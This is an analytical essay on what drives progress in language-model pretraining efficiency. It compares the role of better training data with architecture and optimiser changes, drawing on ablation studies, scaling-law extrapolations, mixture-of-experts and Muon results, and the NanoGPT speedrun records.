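Qwen3's lead is largest in mathematics and code, as one would expect if its developers had chosen the training data with such tasks in mind. Millidge says they did, and that Qwen3 was trained on vast numbers of synthetic mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions meant to raise its benchmark scores. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. Millidge also suggests that Llama 2 would probably still be better at predicting internet spam or obscure forum posts from 2008, though nobody is known to have tested this.

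The published description of the corpus supports part of this. The Qwen Team used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. It also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and other properties, then used small trial models to choose the data mixture. In the description, the team doesn't say that it aimed to raise benchmark scores, and textbooks and worked answers have other uses too. Millidge also exaggerates how crude Llama 2's corpus was. Touvron and colleagues cleaned their data more thoroughly than they had for Llama 1 and gave extra weight to the most factual sources.

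Other researchers have openly chosen training data to match benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method called benchmark-targeted ranking. The researchers convert benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million documents into lists of numbers that represent their content, and score each document by how close it is to the questions. They then train a small classifier to predict these scores for the rest of the collection, and keep the highest-ranking documents. The corpus doesn't have to contain any test questions, so a search for leaked questions wouldn't reveal that a developer had selected the data this way.

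This kind of preparation may help explain why the newer models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo's group lost their lead once every model had the same practice. The study's comparison of Qwen 1.5 with Llama 2 is directly relevant to Millidge's example, because Qwen 1.5 is an ancestor of Qwen3 and its corpus included instructions and answers. Before the practice, Qwen 1.5 was well ahead of Llama 2 at equal compute, and the older Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families improved with compute in much the same way.

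Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, giving the practice only to some of the older models. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without practice, slightly more than the newer models' natural leads. The newer models' advantage also depended on the format of the questions. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, researchers usually compare the probabilities that a model gives to the full text of each answer, and by that method the newer models had no lead. When the team listed the answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. MMLU normally uses lettered options, and switching it to the other method nearly eliminated the newer models' lead. Much of their advantage was therefore skill at multiple-choice questions rather than greater knowledge.

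The mathematics practice set contained about 600,000 problems and 200 million tokens, enough to teach some mathematics as well as the format of the test. Training on this small set erased the newer models' 19-point lead, which supports Millidge's view that the right data can substitute for a great deal of compute. The result is also hard to reconcile with the view that training recipes improved quickly over this period, since a better recipe should have kept the newer models ahead even after all the models had trained on the practice set.

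However, the study doesn't show that progress was zero. The newer models were often small for the amount of text they processed, as Qwen3-4B is, so matching older models at equal compute was itself an achievement. Llama 3 8B, for instance, roughly matched Llama 2 70B. The newer models also kept part of their lead on two harder tests after the practice. The lead fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 points on the hardest MATH problems. The researchers suspect that their practice questions didn't suit these tests. When they cut the number of options in MMLU Pro from ten to four, to match the practice set, the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. The study also ends in mid-2024, before Qwen3.

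A general weakness of the method is that its results depend on the choice of practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Their alternative uses two rounds of reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer, which is used in the first round to teach the format. In the second round, the model answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and the training rewards its most frequent answer without using the correct one.

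They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. In published results, the further-trained versions scored 27 points higher than the original on average, but after the practice the gap almost disappeared. One exception, a version distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel compared later stages of training, not pretraining corpora, so their result doesn't show how Llama 2 would do against Qwen3. But it suggests that data from a stronger model can add abilities that practice with the test doesn't, and Qwen3's corpus contains trillions of tokens generated by other models.

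### Gopher, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT

Practice with exam questions can't easily explain the tenfold lead that DeepMind's Gopher models had over Pythia and Cerebras-GPT on HellaSwag. Dominguez-Olmedo's group found no effect of practice on the standard version of HellaSwag, and Gopher dates from 2021, before developers commonly included instruction data in their corpora. The person who made the comparison presented it as evidence of large gains from methods, but admitted that nothing in the Gopher paper obviously accounted for them.

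Byrnes replied that the corpus was at least as good an explanation. Gopher's developers had 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much book text as in the Pile, the dataset used for the other two families. They drew 27% of the training text from books and another 10% from a large collection of news. Gopher was also two years older than the other models and had a less efficient ratio of parameters to text than Cerebras-GPT. If published methods explained the difference, the newer models should have performed better than Gopher.

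The twentyfold difference in books overstates how much more book text Gopher was trained on. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 81 billion of them from books. At roughly four bytes per token, all the books in the Pile come to about 27 billion tokens. If Pythia went through them about once, Gopher was trained on about three times as much book text, which could still matter for a test about how short passages continue.

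Byrnes also accepts that DeepMind may have tuned its training better or known techniques it didn't publish. The person who made the original comparison thinks something similar, that the other two groups made no simple mistakes but were behind where DeepMind was in 2021. Nobody has trained Gopher's recipe on the Pile, or Pythia's on DeepMind's corpus, so the dispute remains open.

### Predicting scores from data and design

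A statistical comparison of many models might show some of what comparing a single pair can't. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024 were built and what kinds of text they were trained on. Many developers don't publish the make-up of their corpora, so the researchers also had each model write thousands of passages without a prompt and classified the results. Where they could check, the share of web-like text in a model's output closely tracked the share of web text in its corpus (correlation 0.92).

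They then trained a program to predict each model's score on 12 benchmarks, first from only its parameter and token counts, then from the other features as well. Adding the other features reduced the average error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. These percentages measure the improvement in the predictions, not the share of progress due to data or design. The largest reduction was on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 9.5 to 6.9 points. On MMLU, the error fell from 4.0 to 3.5 points.

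Among features unrelated to scale, data features mattered more than architectural ones. The share of code in the training data was especially important. Models with a larger share did better at programming but worse on several language tests, and 15 to 25% seemed to be the best compromise. Architectural choices such as the type of normalisation had only small effects. The Phi models and other recent models trained on synthetic text produced more question words when generating text freely, which fits Millidge's suspicion that their corpora contain many questions and answers.

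The ranking of data above architecture fits Millidge's argument, but it may partly reflect which models were available. A feature that nearly every model shares can't help much with prediction, and the study included only dense transformers, not mixtures of experts. It also recorded little about optimisers. Liu and colleagues say their results are observational and can't establish causes. They did check two findings by training 460-million-parameter models on mixtures with different amounts of code and web text, and the results largely agreed with the predictions. But those experiments varied only the data, so they don't show how its effects compare with those of a better recipe.

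### Spending on labelled data

Millidge's last piece of evidence is how much AI labs spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell labelled data, each have revenue of around $1 billion a year, and Millidge believes most of it comes from large AI labs. The money pays for doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions, answers and examples of reasoning, and for replicas of websites and other software in which models can practise tasks. Millidge guesses that this spending grows three- or fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but admits to lacking the data to show it.

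Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees that buying expert data is a main driver of progress. Greenblatt estimates that if each company's spending on human-made examples and labels stayed at about $100 million a year, AI progress would be less than 25% slower. Companies appear to spend much more on researchers and compute for experiments, and Greenblatt doesn't think spending on data is growing especially fast.

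Greenblatt also argues that human expertise is becoming less of a constraint. Models can now do much of the work of producing data, and labellers mostly add sound general judgement rather than knowledge that the models lack. Skills also seem to transfer between fields. Anthropic doesn't appear to employ many mathematicians or security experts as labellers, yet its models keep improving at mathematics and cybersecurity. Greenblatt allows that this transfer may depend on good labels in some other field. Like Millidge's, these are one person's judgements from incomplete information, and the 25% figure doesn't come from a model or an experiment.

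The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Greenblatt distinguishes buying data from researching better ways to make it, and counts a better filter for web pages as research, even if its designer never looks closely at the pages. Under the definition used here, that filter is data progress. A lab could therefore get most of its gains from better corpora while spending little on labelling. Most of the purchases Millidge describes are for later stages of training, so they are weak evidence about pretraining.

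## Ablation experiments on architecture and optimiser changes

Published models usually differ in several respects, so comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 can't separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithms. In an ablation, researchers replace one component of a model with an older version, keep the training text the same, and measure how much more compute the altered model needs to match the original's performance. Because the text is the same, any gain from the newer component is algorithmic progress.

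In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments of this kind to look for the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues inferred from published results for 2012 to 2023. The figures here come from the revised version of the paper unless stated otherwise. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and measured loss on held-out C4 text.

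The oldest recipe in the experiments is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of language network before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At each token, learned "gates" control how much of the memory stays, what enters it and what influences the next prediction. A transformer replaces this running memory with attention, which lets each token draw directly on every earlier token in the passage, so information from the beginning doesn't have to be preserved through hundreds of updates to reach the end.

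### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates for each version, then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. This loss is equivalent to a perplexity of about 200, which is poor by modern standards.

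| Older component | Newer component | What it does | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | SwiGLU | Activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal encoding | Rotary encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| Normalisation after each step | Normalisation before each step | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | A simpler formula for normalisation | 1.09 |
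| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Sets how the learning rate falls during training | under 1.05 |
| SGD | AdamW | Optimiser; AdamW adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67 |

These gains are mostly smaller than those claimed by the people who introduced the components. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in the literature, where the paper that proposes an improvement usually reports a larger gain than later papers that use it as a baseline. The results also depend on the set-up. SGD, the oldest optimiser here, performed very badly with large batches of text, and came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW only with a small batch and settings that another group had recently recommended. Rotary encoding may matter more for long passages, but these models processed only 128 tokens at a time.

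The gains from separate changes also don't multiply when the changes are combined. The researchers built a "retro" transformer that reverted the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule together. The modern version was 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, although the product of the separate gains was 3.55. Starting from the LSTM, the measured total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with a product of 21.7.

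The researchers suggest that components work best with others of their own generation, just as a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T. If so, each ablation exaggerates the value of the part it removes, and adding up published improvements overstates progress. The size of the effect is less certain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, but comparing individual training runs gave 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

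Either way, small-scale gains fall far short of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers for three changes they didn't test: about 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenisers. Multiplied by 7.9, these give about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

These measurements all come from runs of roughly 1e15 FLOPs, and a multiplier measured at that scale may not hold for a run ten million times as large. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained with the old recipe on compute C performs as well as one trained with the new recipe on C/f(C). If f(C) rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent.

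To find f(C) for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they trained both at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. They then fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Retro transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponents are the slopes of the two lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the transformer's line is steeper. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

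f(C) = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.089) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.089) ≈ 0.0008 × C^0.25

where C is the LSTM's compute. With equal slopes, the exponent on C would be zero and f would be constant. Because the slopes differ, the gain keeps growing:

| Transformer's compute (FLOPs) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | 6.5e15 | 6.5 |
| 1e17 | 2.9e18 | 29 |
| 1e19 | 1.3e21 | 130 |
| 1.3e22 | 1.8e25 | 1,400 |

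The transformer is the same in every row, but its lead over the LSTM slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2017, invented nothing else and simply bought more chips each year, anyone comparing each year's largest model with an LSTM would still have recorded a new efficiency gain every year.

The other scale-dependent change is how developers divide compute between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended in 2020 putting most of any extra compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann's group showed in 2022, with Chinchilla, that the two should grow at about the same rate. At 1.3e22 FLOPs, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. The rule of 20 tokens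 per parameter gives about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction from Hoffmann's loss formula, without training any models. At 1e20 FLOPs the two rules perform almost equally well because they give similar proportions. The newer rule has a multiplier of 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOPs and about 18 at 1e24. The mistake made little difference while models were small, which may be why nobody noticed it for two years. The correction changed how much text developers used but not which text, so the gain counts as an improvement in recipes.

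The modern components in the first table seem to change the slope much less. The fitted exponent is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the retro one, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as constant. Over seven orders of magnitude, though, even this small difference would roughly double the modern version's advantage.

### The accounting at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3e22 FLOPs as the compute of a leading training run in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a gain of 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers proportioned by Kaplan's rule, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6-fold from everything they treat as scale-independent. That last figure is about what mixtures of experts (2-fold) and the modern components (1.33-fold) give together. The product is

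352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The 3,360-fold gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

The total is too uncertain to justify three significant figures. The first version of the paper estimated 6,930-fold, which left a gap of only about a factor of 3, and revising the experiments halved that estimate. In the revised version's sensitivity test, making the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOPs fixed, gives a total of 485-fold or 35,860-fold. The gap could therefore be a factor of 45, or there could be no gap.

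In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the study extends its results about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments, and that scale dependence might itself change with scale. The extrapolation for LSTMs is even longer. The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOPs, and an LSTM would need about 1.8e25 to match a 2023 transformer, which is more than eight orders of magnitude further. The size of the transformer's advantage also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. An LSTM trained with 1.3e22 FLOPs would match a transformer trained with about 230 times less compute, but an LSTM would need about 1,400 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 1.3e22 FLOPs.

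The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. The field spent years learning to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each type of network, and found that adding a second layer or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made the LSTM worse. But they say better settings at every size could still improve the LSTM's slope. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, so a larger study wouldn't be expensive by industry standards.

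Other evidence on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, and a translation study that found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids. The finding that the transformer's lead grows with compute seems fairly safe within the range they tested, but the size of that lead at 2023 compute is a guess.

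### Progress relative to what?

If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on the old recipe chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but its rate of progress is zero when measured against dense transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

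A measured rate of several-fold a year therefore doesn't imply that anyone is inventing new methods. It is also weak evidence of how quickly the next model will improve on the current one, because a recipe's advantage over the LSTM can keep growing even if the recipe is no better than today's transformers.

This may not explain the eight-month halving time. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it mostly does, but a commenter on the post pointed out that Ho and colleagues' data include models of many sizes from each period. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should in principle show no progress. The commenter accepted that, in practice, compute and publication date rise together so closely in the data that their effects are hard to separate. The formula also uses the same exponents for every architecture, so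 it cannot represent a recipe with a steeper slope. Some of the transformer's growing advantage could therefore be attributed to the time trend.

Ho largely accepts the argument but doesn't think the two totals can be compared cleanly, because they measure somewhat different things. On this view, the study by Gundlach's group gives a plausible reason why earlier estimates were several-fold a year. It doesn't check those estimates item by item, and the closeness of 3,360 to 22,000 is weak evidence for either number.

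### Why the gap doesn't measure data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same corpus, so their experiments don't measure the effect of better data. The remaining factor of 6.5 is therefore neither an estimate of that effect nor an upper limit on it. They list data selection as one possible cause of the gap, along with tokenisers, errors in the exponents and many small improvements that they didn't test. One of the coauthors has since denied in an online discussion that data must make up the remainder.

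The study's figure for data, a 3-fold gain, comes from the DCLM project's published experiments comparing web corpora. Most older corpora were within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency, although the project's own corpus did considerably better. Including this gain and the 1.6-fold estimate for tokenisers would reduce the gap from 6.5-fold to about 1.4-fold. But the gap is uncertain by a factor of nearly 100, so this reduction can't confirm the 3-fold figure.

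Another problem is that the 22,000 and 3,360 figures both measure gains in loss, while better data may mainly improve benchmark scores, as Byrnes argues. Even if the 22,000-fold gain could be fully explained without data, this would show only that architecture had produced most of the improvement in loss up to 2023. Better data could still have raised benchmark scores substantially.

Gundlach and colleagues note that the corpus is generally thought to play an important part in setting the slope of the loss curve, and in some theories it is the main influence. If the corpus does affect the slope, better data could also produce gains that grow with compute, and experiments on a single corpus would miss them.

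### Mixtures of experts

The study stops in 2023, and developers have changed their methods considerably since then. One reply to Byrnes lists more than a dozen techniques from the prominent Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that the ablations didn't cover. They include mixtures with hundreds of small experts, a new optimiser called Muon, and latent attention, which compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens. Latent attention mainly saves memory, which makes long passages practical. Byrnes thinks such techniques are probably very important but couldn't find a figure for their effect on efficiency. The effects of mixtures of experts and Muon are easier to measure, and several groups have tested them on a fixed corpus.

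Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks only a few of them for each token, so the model uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to measure the compute multiplier of mixtures of experts over dense transformers. They first found the best learning rate, batch size and ratio of model size to text for each type, to make the comparison fair.

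The multiplier depended mainly on the share of experts used for each token. At the same compute, loss fell as this share shrank, down to 0.8%, the lowest share tested. Expert size also mattered, with the best results at around 12 on the researchers' scale of how finely a layer is divided. For any given design, the multiplier grew with compute. From runs of up to 3e20 FLOPs, the researchers predicted a multiplier of more than 7 at 1e22 FLOPs for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time.

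They then tested the prediction by training a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts used only 0.85 billion parameters for each token, so it needed about a seventh of the compute. It finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks. The published scores of Qwen3 models had suggested a multiplier near 5, but this experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers designed the two models for this comparison.

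Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain, based on older studies, several of which didn't compare the two types at their best proportions. Forethought argues that their study therefore understates how much progress depends on scale, citing Tian's group and an earlier paper on fine-grained experts that estimated a 20-fold gain at only 1e20 FLOPs. The two estimates are far apart, so the rate of growth is poorly known. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that, under some conditions, extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law rather than its exponents, which would make the gain roughly constant.

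If the gain grows, Gundlach's example of reference dependence needs correcting. The series of models would show some progress when measured against dense transformers, though still much less than against LSTMs. The 2023 total wouldn't necessarily change, because most of these finer-grained designs came after 2023.

### Muon

AdamW was the standard optimiser for language models for most of the past decade. It sets the step size for each parameter using a running record of that parameter's updates. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. The update to that matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ gives the strength of the update in each. Muon discards Σ and changes the parameters in proportion to UVᵀ, so that every direction gets a step of the same size and a few strong directions don't dominate the update.

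Supporters often say that Muon halves the compute needed to reach any given loss. *Muon* (2025), for instance, found that it needed 48 to 52% of the FLOPs that AdamW did on models with latent attention and mixtures of experts. The researchers scaled Muon's updates so that it could use the same settings as AdamW, instead of tuning each optimiser separately.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many reported speedups over AdamW reflect a badly tuned AdamW baseline. They showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe could make AdamW twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, a gain as large as those usually claimed for its rivals. They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives one setting at a time until no change helped. Muon and similar optimisers were about 1.4 times as efficient as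 AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, the advantage would disappear in large models.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, think the decline comes from the settings used for larger models, which take too much compute to tune directly. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings to a model's width and depth. With those rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, its advantage vanished quickly as the models grew. A gain or loss that appears to depend on scale can therefore come from a tuning error that grows with scale, for LSTMs as much as for optimisers.

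Such disagreements are hard to settle because the differences in loss are small. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. On that basis, the gap between 1.1 and 1.4 corresponds to roughly 1% of the loss.

Newer results suggest the benefit may be larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) repeats the 1.2-billion-parameter test and again finds that Muon saves about 10%. A variant that holds the overall size of each parameter matrix fixed was 20 to 30% faster, and the speedup grew with the length of training. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the variant reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both optimisers by hand.

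Fewer FLOPs don't always mean faster training. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons of small language and image models trained on equal amounts of data. But AdamW was ahead on the language models after equal training time, because the standard version of Muon spent more than half of that time computing its updates. According to Wen and colleagues, a good implementation can keep the overhead of optimisers like Muon below 10%. Large developers evidently find Muon worthwhile, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it.

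Researchers can avoid the error of multiplying separate gains by adding improvements one after another and measuring the total. In *IMU-1* (2026), a set of architectural changes to a small model lowered the training loss by 1.4%. Switching from AdamW to a variant of Muon lowered it by a further 2.9%, and a modified form of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, lowered it by another 1%. By Qiu's conversion, these changes together reduce the compute needed by a factor of very roughly 2 to 3, and most of the reduction comes from the optimiser.

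These measurements suggest that Byrnes's 10-fold ceiling on gains from recipe improvements since 2018, excluding the transformer and its basic settings, is somewhat low for large models. Byrnes counts mixtures of experts as a 2- or 3-fold gain, but Tian's group measured a 7-fold gain. Multiplying that by 1.33 for the modern components and 1.1 to 1.4 for Muon already gives 10- to 13-fold. The combined gain could be smaller if the improvements overlap, as the older ones did. But even 13-fold over eight years is less than 40% a year, far below the several-fold annual rates that studies of published models report.

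## Retraining GPT-2 faster and more cheaply: the NanoGPT speedrun and nanochat

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss falls to 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, chose this target to match a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Contestants add improvements to an old model rather than removing them one at a time, as in an ablation, so each record shows the combined effect of all the changes so far.

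Contestants may change the architecture, the optimiser, the batch size and the length of the passages, but not the streams of training and test tokens. The model can use only about 124 million parameters for each token, according to Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (March 2026). Because the text and the target stay the same, a faster time must come from a better recipe or from systems work that makes the same chips run the same job faster.

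The rules even exclude one kind of recipe improvement, a new tokeniser. In January 2025, when the record was just under 3 minutes, one contestant finished in 2.77 minutes using a tokeniser with a vocabulary nearly half the size. Jordan lists the run as notable but not as a record, because changing the tokeniser changes the tokens.

### From 45 minutes to seconds

Karpathy's original run took 90 minutes on eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, as Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reported. On eight H100s, the same code reached the target in 45 minutes, and this is the contest's starting time. By October 2026, after nearly 100 records, the time was 39.9 seconds, about 68 times faster. That month Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, announced a run of 6.7 seconds. These are some of the largest steps:

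| Date | Main changes | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 to 31.4 min | 1.43 |
| October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 to 24.9 min | 1.26 |
| October 2024 | New activation function, QK-Norm, different initialisation | 22.3 to 15.2 min | 1.47 |
| November 2024 | Extra connections that bypass layers, limits on extreme predictions | 10.8 to 8.2 min | 1.32 |
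| November 2024 | Attention over much longer stretches of text, with faster code | 7.2 to 5.03 min | 1.43 |
| 2026 | Lower-precision arithmetic, a large n-gram table, new optimiser, fewer layers | 67.6 to 39.9 s | 1.69 |
| October 2026 | N-gram hints | 39.9 to 6.7 s | 5.95 |

Most of the other steps were small. Between January 2025 and the 39.9-second record, only four saved more than 5%.

The n-gram hints work differently from all the earlier changes. Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Some passages in the test text, including one from *Moby-Dick*, occur only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens. On such passages, the loss is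 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them, though most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

This run makes it harder to say that the contest holds data fixed, because the hint table covers about 50 times as much text as the 0.73 billion tokens that contestants trained on in early 2025. The hints still count as a recipe improvement under the definition used here, because a developer with the old recipe couldn't use the extra text in such a short run. But the gain depends on having a lot of text that resembles the test, and the 6ND rule doesn't count the work of building and searching the table. The earlier records are therefore better evidence of how much ordinary pretraining recipes have improved.

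### Sorting the records

By early 2026, contestants had cut the time about 30-fold. Gundlach, who also led the ablation study, analysed the records up to that point. Gundlach asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to read each record's log and assign the record to a category such as architecture, optimiser or systems. If a record combined several changes, Claude had to choose the category that represented it best. Gundlach checked a sample and found the choices fair, but calls the process inherently subjective.

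Architecture was the largest category. It includes changes such as new activation functions and connections between layers, but not a switch to a fundamentally different kind of network.

Another breakdown, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, estimates the effect of individual changes made during 2025. Its rough figures add up to about 19 seconds saved by machine-learning changes and 9 by engineering. The boundary between the two is blurred here too, since the post counts wider use of a less precise number format as machine learning, even though such formats mainly make each operation faster.

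A separate track avoids the sorting problem by fixing both the architecture and the data, so contestants can change only the optimiser. In 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect let AI agents compete on it. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed records set by humans to keep improving.

### Training time and FLOPs

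Gundlach had Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, estimate the FLOPs behind each record to see how much of the speedup came from systems work rather than from saving FLOPs. FLOPs fell almost as much as training time, so everything else contributed only about a 1.1-fold gain. Jordan's figures also suggest that most of the speedup came from saving FLOPs. Between the first run and early 2025, training time fell 15-fold and training tokens fell about 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion.

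A factor of 1.1 seems low given that many of the records came purely from engineering. Just upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes in October 2024. The factor is probably this low because much of the engineering made up for slowdowns that new recipes had introduced. For instance, contestants saved 14% of the training time by dividing Muon's extra computation among the eight chips.

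The starting code was also already fast, so systems work may have contributed more before 2024. Gundlach estimates that earlier gain by comparing the cost of two training runs of the largest GPT-2 model. The original run cost up to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced the model in 2024 for $672, about 74 times less. Chips had become about 10 times cheaper per FLOP, and the new run used about a third of the FLOPs. Better use of the chips would account for the remaining factor of roughly 2.5. Gundlach warns that the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so the true figure could be negligible or quite large.

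### Does the 30-fold gain apply to larger models?

The contest began in 2024 with a recipe much like the one OpenAI used in 2019, so Gundlach spreads the 30-fold gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. This gives a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. Over the contest's 22 months, the rate would be about 6-fold a year, but contestants were partly catching up with techniques that others had already published, such as rotary encoding.

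The ablation study implies almost the same rate for models trained with 1e18 FLOPs, 1.58-fold a year. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close. The two rates agree less well than they appear to, because the ablation figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers. For 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, the ablation results imply a total gain of only 2.85-fold, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8-fold. Gundlach suspects that the ablations missed some improvements, but also that contestants tuned their recipes to the contest and that some of their tricks don't work in larger models.

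Jordan agrees about the tricks, and considers those that impose extra structure on the network the least likely to carry over. One test used the recipe of October 2024, when the contest time had fallen between 3.4- and 3.8-fold. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this recipe matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag and cost 2.5 times less than Karpathy's version. The two savings aren't strictly comparable, because the first was measured at a fixed loss and the second at a fixed benchmark score. Still, most of the gain remained when the model was 12 times larger. Gundlach also finds similar gains at both sizes, slightly larger in the smaller models.

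The fixed model size probably doesn't distort the result much. Karpathy's run used about 80 tokens per parameter and the early-2025 record used about 6, while the optimum is 20. Training at either run's ratio wastes less than 20% of the compute, according to the loss formula from Hoffmann's group.

### Byrnes's tenfold ceiling

These gains are hard to reconcile with Byrnes's estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that recipe improvements since 2018 total roughly 10-fold at most, or about 30% a year. The estimate excludes the transformer and its basic settings. Byrnes allows up to 3-fold for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5-fold for the other changes that Gundlach's group studied, and 2-fold, which is a guess, for everything else.

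The speedrun records reached about a 30-fold improvement without listing a mixture of experts, whereas Byrnes allows only about 3-fold for the remaining changes. Some of the difference must come from tuning to one small model and one test text. But the result at 1.5 billion parameters suggests that such tuning doesn't explain all of it, so Byrnes's ceiling looks too low, at least for small models. Nobody has run the full set of speedrun changes at the scale of a leading lab's models.

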